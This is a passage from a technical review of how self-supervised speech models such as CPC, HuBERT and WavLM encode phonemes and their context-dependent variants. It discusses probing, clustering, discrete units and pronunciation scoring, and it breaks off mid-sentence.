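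The conclusion about neighbours is weaker than the one about position. Word-initial phonemes precede many different sounds and follow whatever ended the previous word. A probe's training data therefore includes a wide range of neighbours, so its success later in the word does not show that it would work with new ones. Liu and colleagues add that the study did not test how well probes trained on the audio itself would transfer. They try to fill both gaps using a speech model.

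### How long a phone remains decodable

Liu and colleagues used a CPC model trained on 6,000 hours of English audiobooks. They took its vectors, one every 10 milliseconds, from the second of three recurrent layers. The acoustic baseline was a log mel spectrogram with 40 frequency bands. The test recordings came from 40 speakers reading other audiobooks.

The first of their three simulations measured how long the model's vectors contain information about a phone. The team trained 160 separate linear probes, one for every 10-millisecond step from 800 milliseconds before a phone's onset to 800 milliseconds after it. The probe for −70 milliseconds is trained to identify a phone from the vector 70 milliseconds before its onset. A phone counts as decodable at a given step if the probe is more accurate than always guessing the most common phoneme.

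Phones were decodable from CPC vectors between 180 milliseconds before onset and 360 milliseconds after it, a window of 540 milliseconds. The window for the spectrogram was 230 milliseconds, from 110 milliseconds before onset to 120 milliseconds after it. The CPC window is more than six times as long as the average phone, which lasted 84 milliseconds, so a single CPC vector must contain information about several successive phones.

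Even the spectrogram's window is nearly three times the length of a phone. Liu and colleagues attribute this to coarticulation, to phones that last longer than average and perhaps to errors in the forced alignment. Alignment can affect such measurements. *Different Phoneme Segmentation Strategies Constrain the Neural Readout of Linguistic Representations* (Mantegna and Parker Jones, 2026) compared two alignment methods using MEG data from 32 listeners. Boundaries from a classical aligner built on hidden Markov models gave more accurate decoding, with a sharper time course, than boundaries from a neural recogniser.

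The order of sounds in English probably also lengthens both windows. Some sequences are much more common than others, so information about the current sound helps a probe predict the next one, even without any acoustic trace of it. A decoding window therefore shows how far information about a phone extends in time, but not how that information got there.

Phones could be decoded from CPC's vectors 70 milliseconds earlier than from the spectrogram. The model has no access to future audio, so Liu and colleagues interpret this lead as prediction, which the model was trained to do. Brain-imaging studies have mostly found phones decodable only after onset. The team considers two explanations: current recordings may not be sensitive enough, or the brain may make its predictions at a higher level, such as whole words.

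### A code that changes over time

If one vector contains several phones, the model needs a way to keep them apart. Liu and colleagues' second simulation used temporal generalisation, a method that Gwilliams and colleagues had applied to the brain recordings. This method trains a probe on vectors from one moment after a phone's onset and applies it to vectors from every other moment.

Suppose that probes trained and tested at the same moment are 90% accurate throughout a phone's decoding window. If the code is stable, a probe trained at 50 milliseconds will also be about 90% accurate at 150 milliseconds. If the code changes, that probe's accuracy may drop to 80% a little later, then to 60%, and finally to chance, while a new probe trained at each later moment still reaches 90%. The vector still contains the information about the phone, but in a different form.

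In the CPC model, with 40% accuracy as the threshold, a phone was decodable for more than 200 milliseconds on average, but no single probe worked for longer than 100 milliseconds. Similarly, in the MEG recordings, phonetic features were decodable for about 300 milliseconds, while each probe worked for about 80. The codes were much more stable in the spectrogram.

Gwilliams and colleagues propose that the changing code helps the brain keep phonemes in order. *Pets* and *pest* contain the same four phonemes, but if the code for /t/ also reflects how long ago the /t/ began, the two words produce different patterns. In their recordings, only 7.3% of the moments at which decoding succeeded overlapped between phoneme positions, compared with 92.5% in the spectrogram. The same mechanism would work in CPC. It also adds variation unrelated to nearby sounds, since two vectors from different moments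 in the same phone can encode its identity differently.

The model's codes also differed by position in the word. Phones later in the word were predictable further in advance, which fits the statistics of speech, because the next sound is easier to guess within a word than at the start of a new one. Word-initial phones remained decodable for longer than later ones. Liu and colleagues checked whether the amount of training data explained this. It does not explain the difference between the first and second positions, which had almost the same number of tokens (4,793 and 4,757).

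A follow-up experiment suggests that the long window and the changing code do not depend on learning speech. *Persistent and evolving encoding of phones reflects general auditory processing* (2025) compares this model with a CPC model trained only on 500 hours of animal calls and environmental sounds. When the second model was tested on English, phones could be decoded from its vectors until about 400 milliseconds after onset, almost as long as with the speech-trained model. Its code also changed over time. Decoding was less accurate than with the speech-trained model but much more accurate than with the spectrogram.

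The model without speech training gave little information about upcoming phones, and its vectors did not retain word-initial phones longer than other phones. These two effects therefore depend on exposure to speech, but the general ability to hold several sounds in a changing code does not.

The network's design may also account for part of the changing code. Liu and colleagues infer from the spectrogram baseline that CPC learned the code during training, but a recurrent network mixes past audio into its vectors even before training. An untrained CPC network would have been a stricter baseline. *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* (2026) compares HuBERT with an untrained version of itself. Over the course of a word, the average vectors of both networks trace a roughly circular path, though the untrained network's circle is flatter. This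 result concerns words rather than phones, but it shows that a network can produce codes that change systematically with time even before training.

### Moving vowel probes between contexts

The third simulation tested transfer between contexts. Different contexts contain different mixtures of phonemes, which could make a probe fail for reasons unrelated to how phonemes are encoded, so Liu and colleagues limited the test to vowels. They defined context either by the vowel's position in the word, from first phone to fourth, or by the type of consonant on each side, which could be a plosive such as /p/, a fricative such as /s/ or a nasal such as /n/. They chose six combinations of consonant types, for example vowels between two fricatives or between a plosive and a nasal.

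For each context, they drew 4,500 vowels from all 40 speakers, trained probes on 80% of them and tested them on the rest. They then tested each probe in every other context of the same kind. This gives 12 pairs of training and test positions (4 × 3) and 30 pairs of training and test consonant contexts (6 × 5).

Probes trained on word-initial vowels performed well above baseline at the three later positions, as in the brain recordings. Probes trained on the spectrogram also transferred, but only slightly. Probes trained at the fourth position transferred somewhat better than those trained at the first.

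Transfer between consonant contexts was uneven. Probes trained on vowels between two fricatives improved relatively little on the baseline when tested on vowels between a plosive and a nasal. The spectrogram probes also did poorly on this pair of contexts. Liu and colleagues suggest that nasalisation made the vowels before the nasal sound too different, because speakers begin to let air through the nose before the vowel ends.

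To see whether this pattern was general, they plotted transfer in CPC against transfer in the spectrogram for every pair. The correlation was 0.97 across the 12 position pairs and 0.60 across the 30 consonant-context pairs. CPC probes transferred best where vowels already sounded alike, and Liu and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a context-invariant code beyond this similarity. They add that the similarity could also explain partial transfer in the brain recordings.

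### Can acoustic similarity explain the transfer?

The argument gives good reason not to infer a context-invariant code from partial transfer. It is weaker evidence that the model has no such code, because a correlation does not reflect any constant advantage. The invented scores below, in percentage points above baseline, illustrate this.

| Test context | Spectrogram | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
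| Same as in training | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Sounds similar | 15 | 30 | 35 |
| Sounds less similar | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Sounds very different | 5 | 10 | 25 |

Across the three new contexts, both models' scores have a correlation of 1 with the spectrogram's. Model A scores twice as high as the spectrogram in every context and loses the same share of its score as the spectrogram does in each new one, so it has gained no invariance. Model B keeps 25 of its 40 points in the most different context, where the spectrogram keeps 5 of 20. Its vectors are clearly more stable across contexts than the audio, but the correlation does not measure this stability. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learning may have added some invariance and say only that partial transfer does not prove it.

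The two correlations also deserve different weight. Squaring them shows that a straight-line relation with the spectrogram can account for 94% of the variation in CPC's transfer between word positions, but only 36% between consonant contexts, which test the effect of neighbouring sounds more directly. Nearly two-thirds of the variation between consonant contexts must therefore come from noise or from something the model adds. The pairs are also not independent. Each position appears in 6 of the 12 pairs and each consonant context in 10 of the 30, so one unusual context affects many points, and the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent pairs would provide.

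When tested on vowels between a fricative and a nasal, the spectrogram probes trained on vowels between fricatives did well around the vowel's onset but then fell below baseline. The CPC probes did not show this pattern, which hints at a difference between CPC and the audio. The model may have compensated for the nasal's effect. A simpler possibility is that, because its vectors summarise past audio, late in the vowel they still contain information from the earlier part, before the nasal had much effect.

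The same memory could explain some of CPC's overall advantage, since a spectrogram frame describes only a brief slice of sound, while a CPC vector also draws on all the sound before it. Giving the spectrogram probes a stretch of past frames would make the comparison fairer. CPC may also make vowels easier to recognise across the 40 speakers. Liu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such models keep phonetic and speaker information in orthogonal subspaces (sets of directions at right angles), which would let a probe identify phonemes regardless of who is speaking.

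Training made phonemes much easier to decode from two transformer models, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained both models from scratch and saved copies during training. They trained probes to identify 38 English phonemes from each copy and scored them by macro-F1, which penalises both missed and false identifications and is 1 for a perfect probe. After 100 training steps, the best layer of each model scored about 0.18. By the end of training, the best layer scored 0.76 in HuBERT and 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0.

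A gain of this size could improve transfer even if the vectors remained as sensitive to context as the audio, as in Model A. Tanibata and colleagues did not test their probes in separate contexts, so their results cannot show whether this happened. The results give limited support to the idea that HuBERT's second round of training most benefits sounds that depend on context. Affricates such as "ch" gained 0.18 over the first round and finished at 0.78, but plosives, whose acoustics also vary greatly with their neighbours, gained only 0.02 and had the lowest final score of any class, at 0.71.

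Transfer can also fail without acoustic differences. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied a small recurrent network that had learned to repeat 30,000 English words. The network received phoneme symbols, so the input for /t/ was identical at every position. A given phoneme changed the network's internal state in similar directions at nearby positions, but in almost perpendicular directions at distant ones.

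To find out whether the network used this rotation, they edited its state so that one phoneme in a word would become another. Edits that turned real words into invented ones worked 72% of the time when the assumed direction rotated with position, compared with 63% when mainly its strength changed. In such a network, a probe trained on first phonemes would probably do badly on fifth ones, even though a given phoneme has the same input at both positions. The finding comes from a single network that never processed audio, but it means that poor transfer between positions can reflect how a model keeps phonemes in order. The team could not test for the same rotation in the brain because the available recordings contained too few repetitions of each phoneme at different positions.

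A stronger experiment on CPC would report, for each context, what fraction of the within-context score remains in a new context. It would compare this fraction with those for two baselines, a spectrogram that includes past frames and an untrained network. If the fraction were larger for the trained model than for both baselines, similar acoustics and network design would not be enough to explain the transfer.

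### How much surrounding audio transformers use

Before running a transfer test on a transformer, it helps to know how far away a sound can be and still affect a phone's vector. Meng and colleagues measured this distance, the effective context, by removing the audio outside a window and by calculating Jacobians.

When HuBERT's input was truncated, the errors of a phone probe were close to normal once the window reached 2 seconds, but the vectors kept changing until it reached about 4 seconds. Some distant audio therefore changes the vector without changing which phone the probe identifies.

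The Jacobian method has an exact definition. If $h_{t,d}$ is number $d$ in the output vector at time $t$, and $x_{\tau,k}$ is number $k$ in the input at time $\tau$, the influence of the input at $\tau$ on the output at $t$ is

$$s(t,\tau)=\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{d}\left(\frac{\partial h_{t,d}}{\partial x_{\tau,k}}\right)^2}$$

With sums over all frames of all recordings, the curve of influence at each time shift $\sigma$ is then

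$$S(\sigma)=\frac{\sum_t s(t,t+\sigma)}{\sum_{\sigma'}\sum_t s(t,t+\sigma')}$$

A tall central peak means that a vector depends mostly on its own frame. Truncation shows the effect of removing audio, but the experimenter has to choose the shape of the window. The Jacobian method measures individual influences without this choice, but it uses tiny changes to the input, which are not the same as replacing one neighbouring phone with another.

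Meng and colleagues first applied the Jacobian method to three supervised models with the same six-layer transformer design, which tracked the pitch of the voice, classified phones and classified words, respectively. All three had curves that dropped quickly on both sides of the centre. The pitch model used the least context, the phone model used more, and the word model, whose curve had the lowest peak and the heaviest tails, used the most. The amount of context thus depends on the task, even when the architecture is the same.

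The higher layers of HuBERT resembled the phone model and used far less context than the word model. In wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, a smaller share of influence came from outside the frame itself than in the phone model. The comparison is not exact, because the supervised models took spectrograms as input, while for the self-supervised models the team measured influence from the output of the convolutional layers. Still, access to the whole recording clearly does not lead a model to use all of it.

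The likely reason is that the self-supervised tasks depend mostly on nearby audio. The target for a hidden frame in wav2vec 2.0 describes about 25 milliseconds of audio, and HuBERT's label also describes a single frame. The middle of an average hidden stretch is only about 150 milliseconds from audible speech, which is usually more informative about the missing sound than speech from several seconds earlier. A word classifier, by contrast, has to combine evidence from the whole word. Robertson and Dunbar give a similar explanation for the limited value of distant audio in CPC. Meng and colleagues did not vary the length of the hidden stretches or the kind of target, so their experiments do not test this explanation.

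Models that use more context do not always recognize phones better. Within the self-supervised models, layers that used more context generally had lower error rates for both phones and words, except for the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0. But the supervised phone and word models used more context than the self-supervised ones and had slightly higher error rates. Meng and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum amount of context, beyond which other factors, such as the amount of training data, matter more. Word error rates stayed high in the first few layers and began to fall only once the layers had reached this minimum.

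### Transfer tests on transformers

Liu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no earlier work testing speech-model probes in unseen contexts. As of December 2026, there still appears to be no published test of this kind for phonemes in wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM. It seems plausible that probes would transfer well to unseen contexts, since Choi and colleagues found that these models encode the previous, current and next phones along separate directions.

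In a related test, Meng and colleagues trained a phone probe on HuBERT vectors from complete recordings and applied it, without retraining, to vectors from shortened ones. With 2 seconds of past audio and 400 milliseconds of future audio, the error rate was 13.7%, compared with 11.9% for complete recordings. HuBERT's code for phones is therefore fairly stable when distant speech is removed. The neighbouring phones stayed the same, so the result does not show whether the code would also be stable if they changed.

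A study of tones by Kirby and colleagues comes closer to changing the immediate context. Tones are pitch patterns that distinguish words in some languages, and like phonemes they vary with their neighbours. The team trained probes on wav2vec 2.0 vectors for two tones in complete utterances, then applied the probes to isolated syllables. Even with vectors from a fine-tuned model, the probes classified the syllables very differently from human listeners. Kirby and colleagues suggest that the model's code for a tone depends on broad context, rather than having a fixed form that context adjusts. But the probes might instead have failed because isolated syllables are unusual input for a model trained on longer recordings.

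## How pronunciation variants of one phoneme group together

A probe trained in one context can fail in another if the two contexts place a phoneme's tokens in different parts of the vector space. The tokens of English /t/, for example, might form one continuous cloud, or separate clouds for words like *tap*, *stop*, *butter* and *kitten*. Choi and colleagues (2025) first looked for such clouds by eye, projecting WavLM's last-layer vectors for the vowel /ʌ/, as in *cut*, onto a two-dimensional map. The vowel split into several groups, and tokens near the centre of a group had phonetically similar neighbours. The map is only suggestive, because flattening about a thousand dimensions into two can create gaps that don't exist in the original space. The team then measured how closely such groups match the surrounding sounds.

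### Matching clusters to neighbouring sounds

The recordings were 156 English utterances by the healthy speakers in TORGO, a corpus of speech by people with and without dysarthria (a motor speech disorder). Two linguists had corrected the phone boundaries by hand. Choi and colleagues ran k-means separately on each phoneme, grouping the vectors of all its tokens into 32 clusters. They then labelled each token with the classes of the phones before and after it. A consonant's class was its place and manner of articulation (velar plosive for /k/, for example), and a vowel's class was its height, backness and lip rounding. The beginning or end of a word counted as a separate class.

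If $C$ is a token's cluster and $E$ its environment, meaning the pair of neighbour classes, the score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{MI}(C;E)}{H(E)}=\frac{H(E)-H(E\mid C)}{H(E)}$$

Here $H(E)=-\sum_e p(e)\log_2 p(e)$ is the entropy of the environments, which is the uncertainty, in bits, about a random token's neighbours. $H(E\mid C)$ is the average uncertainty that remains when we know the token's cluster. The mutual information, MI, is the difference between the two. The score ranges from 0, when the clusters give no information about the neighbours, to 1, when they determine the neighbours completely.

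As a small example, take eight tokens of /t/, two from each of four words, in three clusters.

| Cluster | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | *tap*, *tap* |
| 2 | *stop*, *stop* |
| 3 | *butter*, *butter*, *kitten*, *kitten* |

The four environments are equally common, so $H(E)$ is 2 bits. Clusters 1 and 2 leave no uncertainty about the environment, while cluster 3 leaves 1 bit because it contains two equally common environments. Half of the tokens are in cluster 3, so $H(E\mid C)$ is 0.5 bits and the score is $(2-0.5)/2=0.75$.

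Choi and colleagues compared WavLM and XLS-R, a multilingual model of the wav2vec 2.0 type, with MFCCs and mel spectrograms. Clusters from both speech models contained more information about neighbouring phonemes than clusters from the acoustic features. This information increased throughout WavLM's layers but peaked in the middle layers of XLS-R.

These results show that a token's surroundings affect its position, but they don't show that there are gaps between the groups. K-means would divide even a smooth cloud of tokens into 32 pieces. If the tokens of /t/ shifted gradually with the tongue position of the next vowel, the pieces would still match the environments well.

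Even when an algorithm chooses the number of clusters for each phoneme, that number evidently depends on more than allophony. *UniSAE* (2026) describes a speech-editing system that automatically determines how many variants each English phoneme has. The system found between 2 and 8 per phoneme, including 8 for /n/, 6 for /t/ and 2 for /l/. It also found 7 for /g/ but only 2 for /k/, although /k/ has both aspirated and unaspirated allophones in English and /g/ does not.

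### How much agreement arises by chance

With few tokens per cluster, the score can be high even if the clusters have nothing to do with context. Sorting the eight tokens above into four random pairs gives a score of at least 0.5, because each pair contains at most two environments, which leaves at most 1 bit of uncertainty. With one token per cluster, the score is always 1. With 64 tokens in 32 pairs and 32 equally common environments, $H(E)$ is 5 bits and the score is at least 0.8.

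Nguyen, Epps and Bailey (2009) showed in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* that the mutual information between random groupings has no constant baseline, and that the baseline varies more when there are few data points per cluster. They derived a formula for the mutual information expected by chance, which researchers can use to correct their scores. Poli and colleagues address a related problem in the DiscoPhon benchmark by fixing the number of units, because otherwise a system could match the phonemes perfectly by giving every frame its own unit.

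Choi and colleagues give no chance baseline for their measure. Chance may account for a substantial part of the scores, because TORGO contains so few tokens of some phonemes that the team could not fit 64 clusters to them in a later experiment. The ranking of the representations is more reliable because all of them had the same tokens and environments and 32 clusters, but chance scores also depend on how evenly the tokens fill the clusters, which may differ between WavLM and MFCCs.

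A simple remedy would be to shuffle the environment labels and recalculate the score. *Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* reports this kind of check for a similar score, which measures how much an audio codec's tokens reveal about phonemes. The real tokens scored 0.84 on two test sentences, while shuffled tokens scored 0.22 on one and 0.29 on the other.

### Why neighbours are only a stand-in for allophones

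Choi and colleagues labelled tokens by their neighbouring sounds because TORGO has no phonetic transcriptions distinguishing [tʰ], [t], [ɾ] and [ʔ]. These labels only partly match allophones. The /t/ of *stop* and the /t/ of *steep* are the same allophone, but their labels differ because different vowels follow. Stress also affects which allophone speakers use, but the labels don't include stress. For example, American speakers pronounce the /t/ between vowels as [tʰ] in *attack* and [ɾ] in *attic*.

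A model can also score high if its vector for a phone includes information about neighbouring phones, even if the phone sounds the same in every context. That may explain why WavLM's score keeps rising in layers that combine more of the surrounding speech. Choi and colleagues note that both models' patterns across layers resemble those found for word information in earlier studies. Recordings labelled for a particular allophonic difference, such as aspiration, allow a more direct test.

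### Scoring pronunciation with several clusters per phoneme

If a phoneme occupies several regions of the vector space, a program that judges pronunciation should work better with several reference points than with one. The traditional score, called goodness of pronunciation, is the log probability that a classifier assigns to the intended phoneme. The classifier's last layer has one set of weights per phoneme, which works like a single template for all its allophones. Choi and colleagues' method, MixGoP, instead describes each phoneme $p$ as a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters:

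$$\mathrm{MixGoP}_p(\mathbf{s})=\log\sum_{c=1}^{32}\pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{s}\mid\boldsymbol{\mu}_c,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_c)$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the vector of the token, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_c$ are the centre and spread of cluster $c$, and $\pi_c$ is the cluster's weight. A token scores well if it lies close to any common variant, so being far from [tʰ] does not lower the score of a normal [ɾ].

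The team fitted the mixtures to healthy or well-pronounced speech and applied them to speech from people with dysarthria and from language learners. The table gives each method's correlation with human judgements, using the best features and layer for that method. The correlation is Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The nearest-neighbour method compares a token with the most similar training tokens and uses no clusters.

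| Recordings | MixGoP | Best phoneme classifier | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| UASpeech (dysarthria, English) | 0.623 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| TORGO (dysarthria, English) | 0.713 | 0.682 | 0.704 |
| SSNCE (dysarthria, Tamil) | 0.553 | 0.547 | 0.523 |
| speechocean762 (English learners) | 0.539 | 0.536 | 0.443 |
| L2-ARCTIC (English learners) | 0.182 | 0.312 | 0.189 |

MixGoP scored best on four of the five sets, though its lead on SSNCE and speechocean762 was less than 0.01. Its mixtures also give a badly distorted sound a low score, whereas a classifier can give it a high probability for whichever phoneme it resembles most, because the classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 over all phonemes. This difference would help most with severely atypical speech, and MixGoP's largest gains over the classifiers were on two of the dysarthric sets.

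Increasing the number of clusters from 4 to 32 changed the correlation by at most 0.01 on any set. On TORGO, the only set on which the team also tried a single cluster, several clusters worked better than one in most layers. Choi and colleagues point out that the number of clusters need not equal the number of allophones, because a mixture with enough clusters can approximate any distribution. For the same reason, a mixture could help even if a phoneme's vectors formed one irregular cloud. With MFCCs, MixGoP did much worse than the best classifier (0.182 against 0.430 on UASpeech), so the method depends on vectors whose distances reflect phonetic similarity.

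When the team compared layers, those whose clusters contained more information about neighbouring phones generally gave better pronunciation scores, but the benefit levelled off once the context measure reached about 0.72. Choi and colleagues suspect that the extra information beyond that point concerns wider surroundings, such as the word, and doesn't help in judging a phone. The correlation below 0.72 may have another cause, since layers with more information about neighbours may also represent the phone itself better.

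A more recent method defines the variants by their neighbours from the start. In *A Native-Reference Phone-Class Geometry for Second-Language Pronunciation Analysis*, Raissi, Phan and colleagues (2026) averaged WavLM's vectors for native speakers' phones in each context and measured how far learners' averages were from them. In spontaneous speech, this distance correlated with proficiency at −0.46 when the contexts specified only the preceding phone, and at −0.55 when they specified both neighbours. The correlations are negative because more proficient speakers are closer to the native averages. Both figures use only the frames of the phone itself, so the stronger correlation comes from the finer grouping.

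But proficiency ratings depend on much besides pronunciation. The number of different triphones that occurred in both a learner's speech and the native recordings predicted the ratings even better, with a correlation of 0.60. On read sentences that raters had judged only for pronunciation, Raissi and colleagues got their best results with the preceding phone alone.

### Discrete units

Clustering is also a common way to turn speech into symbols for a language model. K-means runs on frames of all phonemes together, and a program replaces each frame with the number of its cluster, called a discrete unit. The program usually merges consecutive repeats, so 7, 7, 42, 42, 9 becomes 7, 42, 9. A language model can learn to predict the next unit much as it predicts the next piece of a written word, and a synthesiser can turn its output into audio. English has about 40 phonemes, and systems typically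 use a hundred units or more, so most phonemes get several.

Sicherman and Adi (2023), in *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling*, measured how well HuBERT units match phonemes and speakers. On a scale from 0 to 100, a set of 100 units scored 45.5 for phonemes and 1.4 for speakers, while MFCC clusters scored 8.7 and 11.5. When several HuBERT units correspond to one phoneme, they therefore do not mainly represent different voices.

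In another experiment, they rebuilt recordings from a lookup table. The table stored one snippet of real audio for each unit, and a program joined the snippets together. A speech recogniser then transcribed the result. In other versions, the table had a separate snippet for each combination of a unit with its duration or with the units on both sides. These were the character error rates:

| Snippet chosen by | HuBERT, 100 units | HuBERT, 200 units | MFCC, 100 clusters |
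|---|---|---|---|
| Unit alone | 57.5% | 19.9% | 66.1% |
| Unit and duration | 26.6% | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Unit and neighbouring units | 6.3% | 4.7% | 46.6% |

With 100 HuBERT units, adding neighbouring units to the lookup reduced the error rate from 57.5% to 6.3%, close to the 4.4% of a neural synthesiser. Sicherman and Adi suggest that the same phoneme gets different units in different contexts, which would explain why many units seem redundant. The lookup results support this only indirectly, because they show that a single unit still covers audibly different sounds, which the neighbouring units help to tell apart. Snippets from matching contexts probably also join more smoothly. The drop from 57.5% to 19.9% with twice as many units fits the suggestion better, because the additional units divide sounds into more specific variants.

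In *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier (2025) found a similar pattern in WavLM. With 250 units instead of 125, each phoneme had a more specific set of units, and the units did not scatter across unrelated phonemes.

A phoneme can correspond to multiple units for reasons besides context. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*, Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023) studied the units that wav2vec 2.0 uses as training targets, which are computed before the transformer adds information about distant sounds. No phoneme corresponded to a single unit. The average entropy was 3.97 bits, or about 16 equally common units ($2^{3.97}$), and vowels were more variable than consonants (4.28 bits against 3.78). Abdullah and colleagues attributed this variability to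 coarticulation, vowel reduction, speakers and dialects, but did not separate these causes. Some of it must also come from changes in a sound over time, because they counted all the units from the beginning to the end of each phone.

The Mimi study kept the words constant by using two sentences, one read by 58 speakers and the other by 55. Each phoneme had the equivalent of about six equally common tokens. The tokens differed significantly between the sentences for 14 of the 15 phonemes that occurred in both, and those for /s/ barely overlapped. The study interprets the tokens as context-sensitive allophones. But Mimi's tokens are long and often include part of a neighbouring phone, so changing the neighbours would change many tokens even if the phoneme sounded the same.

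Discrete units also leave out some of the information in the original vectors. Yeh and Tang (2024), in *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units*, found that plenty of phonetic information remains in the difference between a HuBERT vector and its cluster centre. Two tokens assigned the same unit may therefore still have vectors that differ in ways that depend on context.

Using context-based divisions of phonemes as training targets can improve a model. In *Pushing the Limits of Unsupervised Unit Discovery for SSL Speech Representation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained HuBERT-style models to predict different kinds of labels for hidden frames, then fine-tuned them on 100 hours of transcribed speech. Without a language model, the word error rates on clean test speech were as follows.

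| Training targets | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| HuBERT's original clusters | 6.3% |
| 39 phonemes and silence | 5.5% |
| Phonemes plus the 500 most common triphones | 5.3% |
| 448 shared triphone states | 4.9% |
| 500 labels for phonemes and frequent phoneme sequences | 4.9% |
| 500 clusters of the phoneme-trained model's vectors | 5.6% |

The phoneme labels came from a recogniser trained without transcribed speech, and the shared states came from a decision tree like those in classical recognisers. The shared states did no better than the labels for phoneme sequences on clean speech, but were slightly ahead on harder recordings (11.1% against 11.3%). The other two sets with about 500 targets gave little or no improvement over plain phonemes, so the number of targets alone does not explain the gains. The shared states may have had another advantage, since in classical recognisers they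 distinguish the beginning, middle and end of a phone.

### From [s] to "sh"

Many pronunciation variants lie on a continuum, although clustering puts them in separate groups. When /s/ comes before /ʃ/, as in *gas shortage*, speakers often pronounce it somewhat like "sh". Shams, Gessinger and colleagues (2024), in *Are Articulatory Feature Overlaps Shrouded in Speech Embeddings?*, followed this change frame by frame in wav2vec 2.0. They trained separate probes for place of articulation, manner of articulation and voicing, and applied them to layer 9, where the probes worked best. They analyzed 48 examples from 12 English sentences, stretching them to a common length of 11 frames and grouping those with similar sequences of probe outputs.

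In the largest group, with 19 examples, the probability of an alveolar sound like [s] fell gradually while that of a postalveolar sound like [ʃ] rose. In another group, with 18 examples, the postalveolar place of articulation became dominant earlier. Shams and colleagues compare the gradual change to gestural blending, in which the movements for two sounds merge.

A third group of eight examples included phrases such as *takes Sheila*, where [k] comes before two fricatives. The manner probe switched from plosive to fricative, but the place probe continued to indicate the velar place of [k] for two more frames. Together the two outputs describe [x], the final sound of Scottish *loch*, which is not an ordinary sound of American English. The alveolar place of /s/ hardly appeared. The team interprets this as the velar place spreading into the fricative and replacing the alveolar place.

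Averaging may make the changes look more gradual than they are. If the place probe switched abruptly at a slightly different frame in each example, the average over 19 examples would still show a smooth transition. The apparent [x] could also arise because the outputs of two independent probes change at different times near the end of [k]. The researchers trained the probes on averages over whole phones but applied them to single frames, so the outputs are least certain at transitions. Comparing these probes with probes on a spectrogram would show whether the model adds anything to the blending already present in the audio.

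### Traces of a dropped consonant

In consonant cluster reduction, speakers drop a consonant from a group of consonants, so that *test* sounds like "tess". It occurs in many varieties of English and is common in African American English. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) asked whether a model's vectors still contain information about the missing sound. They tested wav2vec 2.0 and the encoder of Whisper, a recogniser trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech. They used 6,760 words from interviews with African American speakers in Washington and Detroit. Forced alignment determined which words had lost their final consonant.

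Probes typically distinguished reduced from full pronunciations with 70–80% accuracy. To find out how early this information appears, Mojarad and Tang trained probes on the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the first consonant's frames, such as those of the [s] in *test*. The probes worked well without any frames from the second consonant, and their accuracy increased as more of the first consonant was included. Mojarad and Tang conclude that the vectors contain coarticulatory or contextual information about the second consonant.

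Mojarad and Tang then trained probes on the [n] of reduced words to tell whether the missing consonant was /t/ or /d/, and tested them on full pronunciations by other speakers. In the best layers, accuracy was about 93–95%, compared with 46–53% for probes trained on shuffled labels. They infer that the models represent a reduced cluster as a variant on a continuum with the full one, rather than as a cluster with a sound missing.

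The vectors contain information that identifies the cluster, but this need not be a trace of /t/ or /d/ in the [n]. The models processed the whole utterance, so even the first frame of [n] could contain information about later sounds. Listeners in the gating experiments that inspired the test could not hear those sounds, because the recording stopped before them. Information about the following word could also help a probe detect reduction, because speakers drop the final consonant more often before another consonant (*first place*) than before a vowel (*first area*).

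The high accuracy with /nt/ and /nd/ could also come from word identity. The training and test data had different speakers but could include the same words, so a probe that could identify *went* or *hand* from the vector could also identify the missing consonant. This would also explain why reduced pronunciations were harder to tell from full ones. The researchers had limited the most frequent words to equal numbers of both pronunciations, so identifying one of those words didn't help. Testing the probes on new words, with the audio cut off at the end of the [n], would show how much of the result depends on traces in the [n] itself.

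## How a single frame records the sounds before and after it

A transformer's vector for one sound can contain information about neighbouring sounds. For example, when a speaker drops the /t/ in *went*, the vector for the [n] seems to contain information about the missing /t/. Two studies from 2026 suggest that a frame's vector is roughly a sum of smaller vectors, each describing one property of the previous, current or next phone.

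### Adding and subtracting sounds

Phonologists describe phones by features, such as voicing (vibration of the vocal folds), nasality and the height of the tongue. [b] and [p] differ only in voicing, and so do [d] and [t]. If a model represents voicing in the same way in both pairs, subtracting [t] from [d] should leave a voicing vector, and adding that vector to [p] should give something close to [b]:

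$$\mathbf{r}_{[b]} \approx \mathbf{r}_{[p]} + \left(\mathbf{r}_{[d]} - \mathbf{r}_{[t]}\right)$$

In research on written words, the vector for *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, tested whether similar arithmetic works for phones in the Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, all trained on English. They used recordings from TIMIT, which contains English sentences, and VoxAngeles, which contains words from 95 other languages. Both corpora have hand-marked phone boundaries. They used PanPhon, a database of phonological features, to find all the sets of four phones with matching differences, 236 in TIMIT and 468 in VoxAngeles.

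For each set, they drew random tokens and calculated the average cosine similarity between real tokens of the target phone and the vectors that the arithmetic produced. They compared this average with two baselines. The upper one is the similarity between tokens of the target phone from different utterances, and the lower one is the similarity between the target phone and random other phones. An analogy succeeds if

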